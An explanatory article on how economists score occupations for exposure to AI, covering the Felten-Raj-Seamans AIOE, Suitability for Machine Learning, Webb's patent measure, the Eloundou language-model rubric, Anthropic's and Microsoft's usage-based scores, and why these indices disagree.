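# Measuring which jobs are exposed to AI: the Felten-Raj-Seamans index, Webb's patent measure and their successors

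## What is occupational exposure to AI, and how did the first indices measure it?

Occupational exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which AI could affect the work people do in an occupation, whether by helping them or by doing the work in their place. Economists give each occupation an exposure score and use the scores to study employment and wages. Forecasters and governments use them to judge where AI is likely to matter.

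The scores are based on the task-based model of work, in which a job is a bundle of tasks and a person or a machine can do each one. *Tasks at Work* (2026) gives the example of assembling smartphones, which can be done by craft workers, low-skill workers, people using computerised equipment, or robots. The available technology influences which of them does it. A new technology therefore affects a job through particular tasks, and what happens to the job depends on its other tasks.

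Researchers mostly get their lists of tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The current release, 31.0, has 1,016 occupation titles, 18,838 task statements and 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are more general descriptions that can apply to tasks in different occupations. O\*NET also records how important, relevant and frequent each task is, and how much each occupation uses abilities such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness.

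To build an index, researchers give every task or ability a score for AI and take a weighted average within each occupation:

$$E_k=\frac{\sum_j w_{jk}\,s_j}{\sum_j w_{jk}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the AI score of task or ability $j$, and $w_{jk}$ is its weight in occupation $k$. The indices differ mainly in where $s_j$ comes from.

Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes exposure broadly as the potential for AI to interact with a job, so a high score is not a forecast of job loss. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas also distinguishes AI's capacity to be involved in a job from the extent to which AI could automate the job away. Readers often miss this difference. Imas says a ranking that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made as a weekend project spread quickly on X because it reinforced stories already circulating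 about rapid job loss.

Earlier researchers did try to estimate how many jobs machines could replace. *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2017) reviews two of these estimates. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne concluded in 2013 that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. The OECD started from Frey and Osborne's judgements about tasks but applied them to survey data on individual workers, and arrived at 9%. It argued that people with the same job title do different tasks, so judging a whole occupation at once overstates how many of them a machine could replace. The two estimates differ fivefold despite relying on much the same judgements, which is a good reason to separate the question of which work AI affects from the question of what happens to the worker.

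Three indices from 2018 to 2021 became the standard tools for measuring which work is exposed to AI. Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and colleagues (2022) used all three in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* because each rests on different assumptions about what AI can do.

### Suitability for Machine Learning

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, built their index around machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves at a task through experience. Older automation needed a programmer to write down the rules, so it could not do tasks that people can perform but cannot explain. A machine-learning system infers the rule from examples of inputs and outputs. The tasks it suits may therefore be quite different from those earlier software took over, and an index of "routine" work would not capture them.

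Their score, Suitability for Machine Learning (SML), comes from a questionnaire of 23 statements about a work activity. Workers on CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing platform, rated each one on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One criterion behind the statements is whether people can measure a task's actions and outputs well enough for a machine to learn the mapping between them. Activities scored lower if they involved a lot of physical work, which was still an obstacle for machine learning in 2018.

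The raters scored 2,069 work activities rather than O\*NET's individual tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then applied those scores to the 18,156 tasks that O\*NET links to the activities, and combined the task scores into scores for 964 occupations. This greatly reduces the number of ratings needed, but two tasks in quite different jobs receive the same score if O\*NET files them under the same activity.

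The resulting occupation scores are close together. The mean is 3.47 at every level, but the standard deviation is 0.31 for tasks and only 0.11 for occupations. The middle half of occupations score between 3.40 and 3.50 on a five-point scale. If the 23 statements count equally, a rater could make up that difference by changing the rating on two or three of them by one point.

Averaging does most of this. An occupation in the data has about 19 tasks. If tasks had landed in occupations purely at random, averages over 19 of them would have a standard deviation of roughly $0.31/\sqrt{19}\approx 0.07$, and the actual figure of 0.11 is not far above that. Knowing someone's occupation, in other words, gives only modest information about how suitable that person's tasks are for machine learning. (Brynjolfsson and colleagues also put the spread of task scores within an occupation at 0.596. That figure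 must come from some other calculation, because it is larger than the spread across all tasks together.)

Concierges and mechanical drafters have the highest SML scores (both 3.90), followed by morticians and funeral directors (3.89), credit authorizers and brokerage clerks (both 3.78). Massage therapists have the lowest (2.78), well below animal scientists (3.09), archaeologists (3.11), public address announcers (3.13) and plasterers (3.14). Economists are about average at 3.46. The low-scoring occupations include both manual and academic work, and the link between score and pay is correspondingly weak. An occupation's SML score has a correlation of -0.14 with its place in the wage distribution and 0.10 with its share of the total wage bill.

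Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected firms to redesign jobs rather than simply eliminate them, because most occupations had some tasks highly suitable for machine learning but few if any consisted entirely of such tasks. Firms would give the suitable tasks to machines and combine the remaining ones into new jobs. The researchers treated variation in suitability within a job as a sign of how much there was to reorganise. Their argument uses a simple case in which output requires every task in fixed proportions and machine learning does some of them for free. A worker whose contract still requires a fixed mix of both kinds of task spends hours on work that machines could do for free, which leaves fewer hours for the tasks only a person can do. The firm gains only when it changes the contract.

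The questionnaire covers only technical feasibility, not cost, law, custom or managers' willingness to reorganise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warned that the rubric would need updating as machine learning advanced.

### AI Occupational Exposure

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans began by listing things that AI systems do, such as recognising images or translating text, and asked which human abilities each one relates to. O\*NET describes every occupation by the same 52 abilities, so a score for each ability is enough to score all the occupations.

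The first version of the Felten-Raj-Seamans index, presented in *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (2018), estimated which occupations AI had changed most between 2010 and 2015. In the December 2017 draft, the method began with records of AI progress kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation. Image recognition, for example, had eight metrics. Felten and colleagues put these on a common scale, measured progress as a function of the logarithm of the error rate, and combined the results into one slope for the category. Categories with little or no data got a slope of zero. Computer science PhD students helped fill in a matrix linking the categories to abilities, and Felten and colleagues then weighted each ability by its role in each job. As a check, they compared the scores with the government's list of occupational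 descriptions due for revision, and found a statistically significant but tiny positive correlation of 0.07.

The version that other researchers adopted is the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), which Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, published as an open-access article in the *Strategic Management Journal*. It looks forward, so the progress slopes are gone. What remains is a list of ten applications. Four deal with language (language modelling, translation, reading comprehension and speech recognition), three with pictures (recognising them, generating them and answering questions about them) and two with games (strategy games such as chess, and real-time video games). The tenth is recognising instrumental music tracks. Gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated how related each application is to each ability,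 which gives a number $x_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for application $i$ and ability $j$. The exposure of an ability is the sum over the ten applications:

$$A_j=\sum_{i=1}^{10}x_{ij}$$

An ability that scored 0.5 with every application would have an exposure of 5. The occupation score is then

$$\mathrm{AIOE}_k=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52}A_j\,L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52}L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}$$

where $L_{jk}$ is the prevalence of ability $j$ in occupation $k$ and $I_{jk}$ its importance. O\*NET rates prevalence on a scale up to 7 and importance on a scale up to 5, and Felten and colleagues divide each rating by its maximum so that the two count equally. For chief executives, oral comprehension has an importance of 4.5 and a prevalence of 4.88, so its weight is $0.90\times 0.70$, or about 0.63. Static strength has a prevalence of 0 and drops out altogether.

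The denominator matters more than it may seem to. Without it the index would be a running total, and any occupation that calls on many abilities would score high simply because there is more to add up. Surgeons and physicists show the effect. On the raw total they are neighbours, third and fourth of all occupations, at 3.28 and 3.14 standard deviations above the mean. But surgeons need physical, psychomotor and sensory abilities as well as cognitive ones, while physicists rely heavily on a smaller and largely cognitive set. Once Felten and colleagues divide by the total weight of the abilities each job uses, physicists are still well above average at 1.35 standard deviations, in 61st place. Surgeons fall to 387th out of 774, at -0.05. (A negative score only means below average, since the final step sets the mean to zero and the standard deviation to one.)

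Genetic counsellors rank first on the AIOE, followed by financial examiners, actuaries, purchasing agents and budget analysts. Dancers rank last, just below fitness trainers and the helpers of painters and plasterers. The ordering is much tidier than the SML one, with office jobs that need a degree at the top and physical jobs at the bottom. Cognitive abilities account for most of this ordering because all ten AI applications relate most strongly to them. Surgeons and meat slaughterers both need steady hands and dexterous fingers, but surgeons are at the 52nd percentile and slaughterers at the 2nd because surgery requires more reasoning and problem-solving.

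Non-cognitive abilities also affect an occupation's exposure. Cognitive abilities make up 80% of the total by weight for both accountants and mathematical technicians, but accountants are at the 99th percentile of exposure and mathematical technicians at the 68th. Accountants' remaining abilities are nearly all sensory, such as hearing and vision, which relate more closely to AI than physical strength or coordination does.

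Gig workers may not know how video-game playing relates to, say, inductive reasoning. But when Felten and colleagues rebuilt the matrix using only respondents with graduate degrees, or with degrees in computer science or engineering, it stayed much the same. They also found that the scores correlate with demand for AI skills in job postings. Another possible problem is that the procedure weights the applications equally, although chess and language modelling hardly seem equally relevant to office work. Felten and colleagues replied that this choice makes little difference, since every application is linked to the same abilities.

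A test of that reply came with ChatGPT. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, put a weight $\alpha_i$ on each application,

$$A_j=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\alpha_i\,x_{ij}$$

and set it to 1 for language modelling and 0 for the other nine. Throwing away nine tenths of the matrix barely disturbed the scores as a whole: the new ones correlate with the old at 0.979. So the AIOE is robust, but the same number also suggests that it can hardly tell one kind of AI from another. In practice it is close to a scale of how cognitive a job is.

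Only four occupations, however, appear in the top 20 of both lists: judges, psychologists, arbitrators and college history teachers. Telemarketers moved into first place, and 14 of the top 20 are now college and university teachers, where the original list had only the history teachers. Even with a correlation of 0.979 across several hundred occupations, jobs with nearly equal scores can easily change places, so a newspaper's list of the ten most exposed jobs may depend on small differences in score. *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023), a follow-up the next month, added image generation.

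Felten and colleagues say in every version of their index that they are agnostic about whether AI helps or replaces the worker. They use the example of telemarketers, whose exposure score would be the same whether software listened to the customer's answers and gave the telemarketer suitable prompts or a bot made the call.

### Webb's patent measure

SML and AIOE both depend on people's opinions about AI. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, used patents instead. A patent describes what an invention does and an O\*NET task statement describes what a worker does, so where their wording overlaps, someone has been trying to build a machine for that task.

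Webb uses a language-processing program to extract each verb and the noun it acts on from the titles of AI patents. A title such as "method for diagnosing disease" would give the pair (diagnose, disease). Inventors and job analysts seldom choose the same nouns, so Webb replaces each noun with a broader group from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, in which "dog" and "cat" both come under "animal". This produced 8,000 verb-object pairs from 16,400 patents, according to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*.

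Each pair $c$ then gets a relative frequency, its count $f_c$ as a share of all the pairs in the AI patents:

$$rf_c=\frac{f_c}{\sum_{c'}f_{c'}}$$

Webb runs the same extraction on the O\*NET tasks and looks up the frequency of each pair it finds there. With $K_i$ for the set of tasks in occupation $i$, $S_k$ for the pairs in task $k$, and $w_{ki}$ for the weight of the task in the occupation, the score is

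$$\mathrm{Exposure}_i=\frac{\sum_{k\in K_i}w_{ki}\sum_{c\in S_k}rf_c}{\sum_{k\in K_i}w_{ki}\,|S_k|}$$

which is a weighted average over all the pairs in the job.

Webb works the method through for precision agriculture technicians, who use sensors and mapping data to manage crops, and two of their tasks are enough to show the arithmetic. The task of analysing geospatial data has a weight of 0.048 and contains two pairs, which score 0.469 and 0.837 on the scale of Webb's table. The task of maintaining records has a weight of 0.049 and contains one pair, which scores 0.000. Together they give

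$$\frac{0.048\times(0.469+0.837)+0.049\times 0}{0.048\times 2+0.049\times 1}\approx 0.43$$

The two tasks have almost the same weight, but the geospatial one counts about twice as much because the program found two pairs in it. If Webb had averaged within each task first, the result would have been 0.32. A job's score therefore depends a little on how wordy its O\*NET entry is. Record-keeping scored zero because hardly anyone was patenting AI for it under that description, not because it is safe from computers, which have been doing it for decades. The Webb score reflects where inventors were putting their effort before ChatGPT.

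Webb also defines "exposure" more narrowly than the AIOE does, as exposure to automation, and assumes that AI will substitute for labour as earlier technologies did. Webb had first applied the method to software and industrial robots, and found that employment and wages fell in the exposed occupations. Webb found that AI, unlike those technologies, is directed at high-skilled tasks. The highest-ranked occupations include clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers, optometrists and power plant operators.

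## How are jobs scored for exposure to language models?

The standard score for exposure to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, grew out of SML. Daniel Rock, one of SML's three creators, worked on it with three researchers at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, replaced SML's 23 statements with a single test. A task is exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality of the result. (The title puns on "generative pre-trained transformers", the type of model, and "general-purpose technologies" such as the steam engine.)

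Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% cut-off somewhat arbitrary, but they set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of their estimates. In their trial ratings, the cut-off mostly picked out tasks where a model could do the core of the work.

### Three classes of task and three scores

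Annotators put each task in one of these classes:

- E0, not exposed: a language model saves less than half the time or makes the result worse. Repairing equipment is E0, and so is anything that needs a lot of face-to-face contact.
- E1, directly exposed: a chatbot such as ChatGPT can halve the time by itself, for example in translating a text or editing code.
- E2, exposed with added software: the model alone falls short, but someone could build software on top of it that halves the time. One example is a tool that suggests live replies to customer service agents.

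Tasks that depend on images had a separate label, E3, which Eloundou and colleagues merged into E2.

The boundary between E1 and E2 reflects the models of early 2023. Annotators had to imagine a model that handles only text, takes in at most 2,000 words and has no information from the past year, so summarising a short report was E1 and summarising a long one was E2. Other tasks were rated E2 for reasons that have little to do with the model. The rubric's examples include an allergist prescribing medication, because a human still has to make the final decision, and negotiating a contract, because many people would have to agree to work in a new way. Chatbots can now read long documents and search the web, so a rater today would move some E2 tasks to E1. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) re-rates the tasks with newer models on that basis.

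An occupation has three scores, which differ only in how much an E2 task counts. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the shares of the occupation's tasks in E1 and E2, then

$$\alpha=e_1,\qquad \beta=e_1+\tfrac{1}{2}e_2,\qquad \zeta=e_1+e_2$$

A hypothetical job with ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, five are E2 and three are E0, has an alpha of 0.20, a beta of $0.20+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.50=0.45$ and a zeta of 0.70. (For real occupations, Eloundou and colleagues usually give the tasks that O\*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones.) Alpha measures the job's exposure with a chatbot alone, and zeta measures its exposure once somebody has built all the software the annotators could imagine. Beta, the main score, is halfway between them. It gives E2 tasks half weight to reflect the extra investment that the software would need, but the choice of one half is a convention, not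 an estimate from data.

### Who rated the tasks, and how far they agreed

Eloundou and colleagues collected one set of ratings from people and another from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The researchers themselves rated the work activities that clearly need physical effort or dexterity, and annotators who already reviewed model outputs for OpenAI rated the remaining activities and some of the individual tasks. GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks. The researchers had adjusted its version of the rubric to bring its answers closer to human ones, so the two sets are not fully independent. They also ran GPT-4 a second time with slightly different wording.

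| Score | Humans and GPT-4: agreement | Humans and GPT-4: correlation | GPT-4 with two wordings: agreement | GPT-4 with two wordings: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 80.8% | 0.223 | 91.1% | 0.611 |
| Beta | 65.6% | 0.591 | 76.0% | 0.705 |
| Zeta | 82.1% | 0.654 | 82.4% | 0.680 |

The alpha row looks contradictory, with agreement on four tasks in five and a correlation of only 0.22. The reason is that E1 tasks are rare. Humans put 15% of tasks in E1 and GPT-4 put 14% there. Those two shares and the agreement rate are enough to work out roughly what happened to every 100 tasks:

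| | GPT-4: E1 | GPT-4: not E1 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: E1 | 5 | 10 |
| Humans: not E1 | 9 | 76 |

Humans and GPT-4 agree on 81 tasks, but 76 of those are tasks that both label as not E1. GPT-4 identifies only 5 of the 15 tasks that humans label E1. Two raters who assigned the same numbers of E1 labels at random would agree on about 75 tasks, so 81 is only slightly better than chance. The correlation is low because it doesn't count agreement expected by chance.

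The raters do better on zeta, where their 82.1% agreement is well above chance. Humans label 47% of tasks as exposed on this measure and GPT-4 labels 56%, so random labels would match only about half the time. Agreement is lowest on beta because the raters have to match on three classes instead of two. But a disagreement between E1 and E2 is only half a point on the scale, so the correlation stays fairly high.

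The raters mostly agree on whether a language model could ever speed a task up enough, but mostly disagree on whether it could do so without extra software. That makes alpha the least reliable of the three scores, even though its definition is the simplest. Averaging over an occupation's tasks removes much of the disagreement, but less at the top of the scale, where humans rated 15 occupations as fully exposed on zeta and GPT-4 rated 86.

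### The headline results

The best-known results use beta. About 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. These task shares are weighted, because beta counts an E2 task as half a task. The invented job above therefore scores below half even though seven of its ten tasks are exposed, and an occupation made up entirely of E2 tasks would score exactly half.

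By the human ratings, the share of workers in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed falls from 19% to 3% with a chatbot alone (alpha) and rises to 49% with all the added software (zeta). When *GPTs are GPTs* appeared in *Science* in 2024, it led with this contrast and gave the figures as 1.8% of jobs and just over 46%. Nearly all of the difference comes from E2 tasks, for which much of the software did not yet exist.

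Survey researchers have the highest beta in the human ratings (84%), followed by writers and then by interpreters and translators. Animal scientists come fifth, although they were second from the bottom on SML. Mathematicians rank first in GPT-4's ratings, which label all their tasks E1. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics, have no exposed tasks in either the human or the GPT-4 ratings.

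Exposure generally rises with the preparation a job needs. The average human beta is 0.06 for jobs that need little or none, 0.47 for those that typically need a bachelor's degree and 0.43 for those that need a higher one. Better-paid occupations also tend to score higher, whereas SML had almost no relation to pay. Scores are higher for jobs that rely on writing and programming and lower for those that rely on science and critical thinking.

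### Limits that the researchers named

The annotators knew language models well but not most of the jobs, and Eloundou and colleagues say that good labels would have to come from people who do the work. Often the annotators did not know which occupation they were rating. O\*NET lists the same activity, "execute sales or other financial transactions", for gambling cashiers and online merchants, although the cashiers do it in person and the merchants at a computer. The scoring also disregards how important each task is, so barbers come out as fairly exposed. Using O\*NET's importance ratings did not change the overall findings much.

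GPT-4's labels shift with the wording of the rubric and the order of the prompt. Both human raters and GPT-4 had trouble rating tasks where several people would have to change their habits, such as meetings; tasks where rules or custom call for human judgement, such as counselling; and tasks that other software already does, such as restaurant bookings.

A more basic worry is that a list of tasks may not describe a job at all. People may need skills that no task statement mentions, and some tasks depend on others being done first. Eloundou and colleagues accept that most of their analysis would be invalid if the breakdown into tasks were wrong. They also don't predict when firms will adopt the technology.

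### Anthropic's observed exposure

Anthropic and Microsoft have used logs from their chatbots to score occupations. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published its score, called "observed exposure", in March 2026. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) examines which of the tasks that a language model could speed up are already being done with Claude at work. It uses traffic from August and November 2025, both from people chatting with Claude and from software that sends it requests automatically.

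Mouchel and colleagues write out the score of task $i$ as

$$r_i=\mathbf{1}[\text{work uses}_i\ge 100]\times\mathbf{1}[\beta_i\ge 0.5]\times a_i$$

The two terms in brackets equal 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A task therefore counts only if it appears at least 100 times in work-related use, or about 0.0025% of the traffic, and has an Eloundou score of at least 0.5. The last factor, $a_i$, is 0.5 when people use Claude only for assistance and rises to 1 when they hand over the task completely. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by Claude's estimates of the time workers spend on each task.

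Suppose the ten tasks of the invented job take equal time, and four of its seven exposed tasks pass the traffic minimum. If people use Claude to automate one of the four and to help with the other three, observed exposure is $(1+3\times 0.5)/10=0.25$, compared with a beta of 0.45. Observed exposure would stay at 0.25 even if people also started using Claude heavily for one of the three E0 tasks.

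Observed exposure inherits the rubric's judgements, including its mistakes. For now the filter excludes little, because only 3% of Claude usage falls on E0 tasks. That low share supports the rubric, as does the 68% of usage that falls on E1 tasks, which are only about 15% of all tasks. The filter is more of a problem for tracking how observed exposure catches up with theoretical exposure as AI improves and spreads, which is how Massenkoff and McCrory intend to use the measure. A task that the raters thought out of reach in 2023 will stay at zero however many people use AI for it, so Massenkoff and McCrory suggest updating the ratings.

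Observed exposure is currently far below theoretical exposure. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Law, custom and the need for special software or human checking account for some of the difference. Authorising drug refills counts as fully exposed under the rubric, for instance, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure at 75%, followed by customer service representatives, and data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of workers are in occupations with zero observed exposure, such as cooks and lifeguards.

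A job with zero exposure to Claude can still be exposed to robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (September 2026) has a separate index for robots, which can do three-quarters of physical tasks, though mostly in limited settings. Measured by working time, about 80% of job tasks are exposed to robots or language models. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks, which shows that a capability score can far exceed what employers would actually automate.

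Massenkoff and McCrory had to make several judgement calls, such as how much use is enough and how much more weight to give automation than assistance. They report that other choices hardly change the ranking of occupations. But the extra weight on automation changes what the score means. They present it as a measure of displacement risk, whereas the AIOE and the Eloundou scores do not distinguish between AI helping workers and replacing them.

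In a survey launched in April, Anthropic (2026) asked roughly 9,700 Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. Across occupations, the answers were generally lower than theoretical exposure and higher than observed exposure. The gap with theoretical exposure is unsurprising because doing a task alone is a stricter standard than halving the time it takes. The gap with observed exposure is also unsurprising because the survey reached frequent users, about 30% of them in computer and mathematical jobs, which make up 4% of US employment.

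### Microsoft's applicability score

Microsoft's score is based on chatbot conversations rather than the Eloundou rubric. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They separated what the user was trying to do from what the AI did. When someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, and the AI's action is to train a person to use it. The goal and the action are relevant to different sets of occupations. In 40% of conversations, the two had no work activity in common.

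GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, matched each conversation to O\*NET's 332 "intermediate" work activities, and three human annotators checked a sample of the labels. Tomlinson and colleagues preferred these broad activities to individual tasks because they could not tell a user's job from a log. More than 30 occupations have their own task statements about programming, for example, and a request for code could come from any of them. With activities, one conversation counts towards all of those occupations. As with SML, the drawback is that quite different jobs can get the same credit.

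The score for occupation $i$ adds up its activities $j$:

$$\text{Applicability}_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[f_j\ge 0.0005]\,c_j\,s_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the activity's weight in the occupation and $f_j$ is its share of all Copilot activity. An activity counts only if $f_j$ is at least 0.05%, and a larger share does not raise the score. The completion rate $c_j$ is the share of conversations in which the AI finished what the user wanted, as judged by a smaller model. The scope $s_j$ is the share of conversations in which Copilot could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Editing a whole report has a wide scope, but explaining what a mitochondrion is covers very little of biological research. An activity that makes up a fifth of a job, with a completion rate of 80% and a scope of 50%, adds $0.2\times 0.8\times 0.5=0.08$. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate the score once for user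 goals and once for AI actions, and take the average.

Sales, computing and office work come out near the top. The scores correlate with the Eloundou scores at 0.73 across occupations and at 0.91 across broad occupational groups. This is better evidence for the rubric than Anthropic's figures, because Tomlinson and colleagues did not build the rubric into their measure. But they do not interpret a high score as a sign of either automation or assistance. If AI makes software developers 50% more productive, a company could hire fewer of them or take on more ambitious projects and hire more, and chat logs don't record that choice.

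They also decline to estimate how many workers are exposed. When they varied the minimum from 0.001% to 1% of activity, the share of workers above any given level of exposure changed greatly, while the order of occupations stayed much the same. They chose 0.05% because it left the fewest occupations with no coverage or full coverage, which helps in ranking jobs but doesn't make a count of exposed workers reliable. Yin and Ogut (2026) argue in *Who Uses AI?* that even the ranking partly reflects who uses a particular company's product.

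## Why do the indices disagree about which jobs are exposed?

The AIOE and the Eloundou score rank jobs similarly, but the Webb score's ranking is almost unrelated to either. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared the three across 773 occupations and found a correlation of 0.86 between the AIOE and the Eloundou score. The Webb score had a correlation of 0.03 with the AIOE and -0.03 with the Eloundou score.

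Rai also compared the scores with two simple indices of how much cognitive and how much manual ability a job needs. The AIOE correlates with the cognitive index at 0.85 and with the manual one at -0.91. The Eloundou score's correlations are 0.70 and -0.83. Rai concludes that both scores are largely measures of the cognitive content of work, relabelled as exposure to AI. The ten applications behind the AIOE add little variety, since a single component accounts for about 88% of the variation among them. Webb's score correlates at only 0.13 with cognitive content.

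Eloundou and colleagues regressed their score on wages and earlier measures of exposure to AI and automation, which together explained between 60% and 72% of its variation. This does not necessarily mean that the measures agree, because a measure can help predict the score even if it runs in the opposite direction. Jobs with high scores for exposure to robots, for example, tend to have low scores for exposure to language models. The robot score therefore helps explain the Eloundou score even though the two pick out different jobs.

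In the same regression, the coefficient on the AIOE is close to zero. Eloundou and colleagues write that the AIOE is mostly uncorrelated with their score, whereas Rai puts the correlation at 0.86. The coefficient measures only what the AIOE adds to the other measures in the regression, which already show how manual or routine a job is. The 60 to 72% figure is therefore compatible with Rai's finding. General facts about a job are enough to reconstruct most of its exposure to language models, whether or not any two indices agree.

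### One common factor, and Webb outside it

Economists have also used factor analysis, which estimates how far several measures reflect one hidden factor. Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, analysed six measures: the AIOE, the Webb score and four sets of ratings that different AI models had made with the Eloundou rubric. A measure's correlation with the hidden factor is called its loading. Five of the measures have loadings between 0.90 and 0.96, while the Webb score's is 0.07. Squaring the loadings shows that the factor accounts for at least 81% of the variation in each of the five, and about half of 1% of the variation in the Webb score.

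The five measures agree partly because four of them use the same rubric. The AIOE doesn't use it but still agrees with the other four. Ogut and Yin built a ranking without any AI scores by extracting the main component from 232 O\*NET attributes. Jobs rank high on it if they involve written comprehension and computers, and low if they involve strength and dexterity. Its rank correlation is 0.91 with the AIOE, 0.87 with a score that combines the five measures, and -0.07 with Webb's measure.

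In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, Espinal Maya (2026) analyzed 11 indices across 207 occupations. A general "cognitive" component explains 62% of the variation, and a second component, which separates scores for AI helping workers from scores for AI replacing them, explains another 15%. The second component may partly reflect the choice of indices, because some of the 11 are Espinal Maya's own and were built by asking Claude about that distinction.

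This is not obviously a fault, since language models do cognitive work and an index that ranked dancers above accountants would be wrong. But when economists use the scores to estimate what AI has done to jobs, anything else that affected office work at the same time will look like an effect of AI. Rai found that the positive link between exposure and wages reverses after controlling for cognitive content, and recommends that studies include this control. The advice is sound, but it leaves studies little variation to work with, because manual ability alone accounts for 83% of the variation in the AIOE (a correlation of -0.91). Webb's score avoids this problem, but Rai did not test whether it is a good measure of exposure to AI.

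### Abilities, tasks, patents and use

The indices disagree partly because they define exposure differently. The AIOE scores a job's abilities, Eloundou and colleagues score its tasks, Webb matches its tasks to patents, and Anthropic and Microsoft look at what people do with a chatbot. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the ILO, the UN's labour agency, reports a correlation between exposure and wages of -0.56 for Frey and Osborne's automation estimates, -0.07 for SML, 0.27 for Webb, 0.42 for the Eloundou score and 0.54 for the 2018 version of the Felten index. Whether new technology appears to affect mainly low-paid or high-paid workers therefore depends on the index used.

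Patents cover a different range of technology from chatbots. Power plant operators and chemical engineers are near the top of Webb's list, presumably because inventors patent systems that monitor and control equipment, and a language model does little of that. The ILO brief adds that many patented inventions never reach commercial scale, and that companies leave many important AI models unpatented. Webb's score and the Eloundou score can therefore disagree even if both are accurate.

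Actual use also differs from what AI could do. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of US workers which tasks they use generative AI for. Exposure scores explain some of the variation in use between occupations and tasks, but far from all of it. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers use AI. An occupation's score cannot capture the difference between two people who do nearly the same work when only one of them uses AI. Across 333 occupations, Ogut and Yin found a rank correlation of only 0.28 between their combined exposure score and the share of workers who say they use AI.

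### Credit for software that does not exist yet

Two indices can use the same tasks and the same definition and still produce very different counts of exposed workers. The weight on E2 tasks, which a language model could speed up only with added software, is enough to do it. Mouchel and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recalculated the number of US workers in occupations with a score above 0.5 while moving that weight from 0 to 1. They did this for GPT-4's original ratings and for two versions of their own index:

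| Weight on E2 tasks | Original ratings (millions of workers) | MIT index (millions) | MIT index fitted to Claude usage (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

On the original ratings, raising the weight on E2 tasks increases the share of workers in highly exposed jobs from about 4% to about 57%, without changing the rating of any task. The rise is steepest between weights of 0.25 and 0.5 because so many occupations consist largely of E2 tasks. For example, a job with 12% of its tasks in E1 and 80% in E2 scores $0.12+0.25\times 0.80=0.32$ at a weight of 0.25 and $0.12+0.5\times 0.80=0.52$ at a weight of 0.5, which is just enough to count as highly exposed.

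The MIT index comes from labels assigned by seven AI models with downloadable weights, made by six developers and each small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They include versions of Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. For each of 18,796 tasks, a model receives up to five relevant passages from recent news and research, and facts about working conditions in that occupation. It must split the task into two to five steps and base its label on the step that takes the most time, so that a task doesn't count as exposed just because AI can speed up a minor part of it. The model must also assume an up-to-date AI system that can use ordinary office software.

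The new models rated tasks with a better AI system assumed, and six of the seven put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4's 13.5%. But they labelled only between 12% and 24% of tasks as exposed only with added software or image processing, compared with GPT-4's 41.4%. Their ratings thus generally attribute more exposure to AI as it is and much less to software that someone might build. As a result, the MIT index has more exposed workers than the original ratings when tasks that need these additions have a weight of 0, and fewer when the weight is 1. The order of occupations also depends on the weight. The version fitted to Claude usage has a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original scores at a weight of one half, but only 0.54 at zero.

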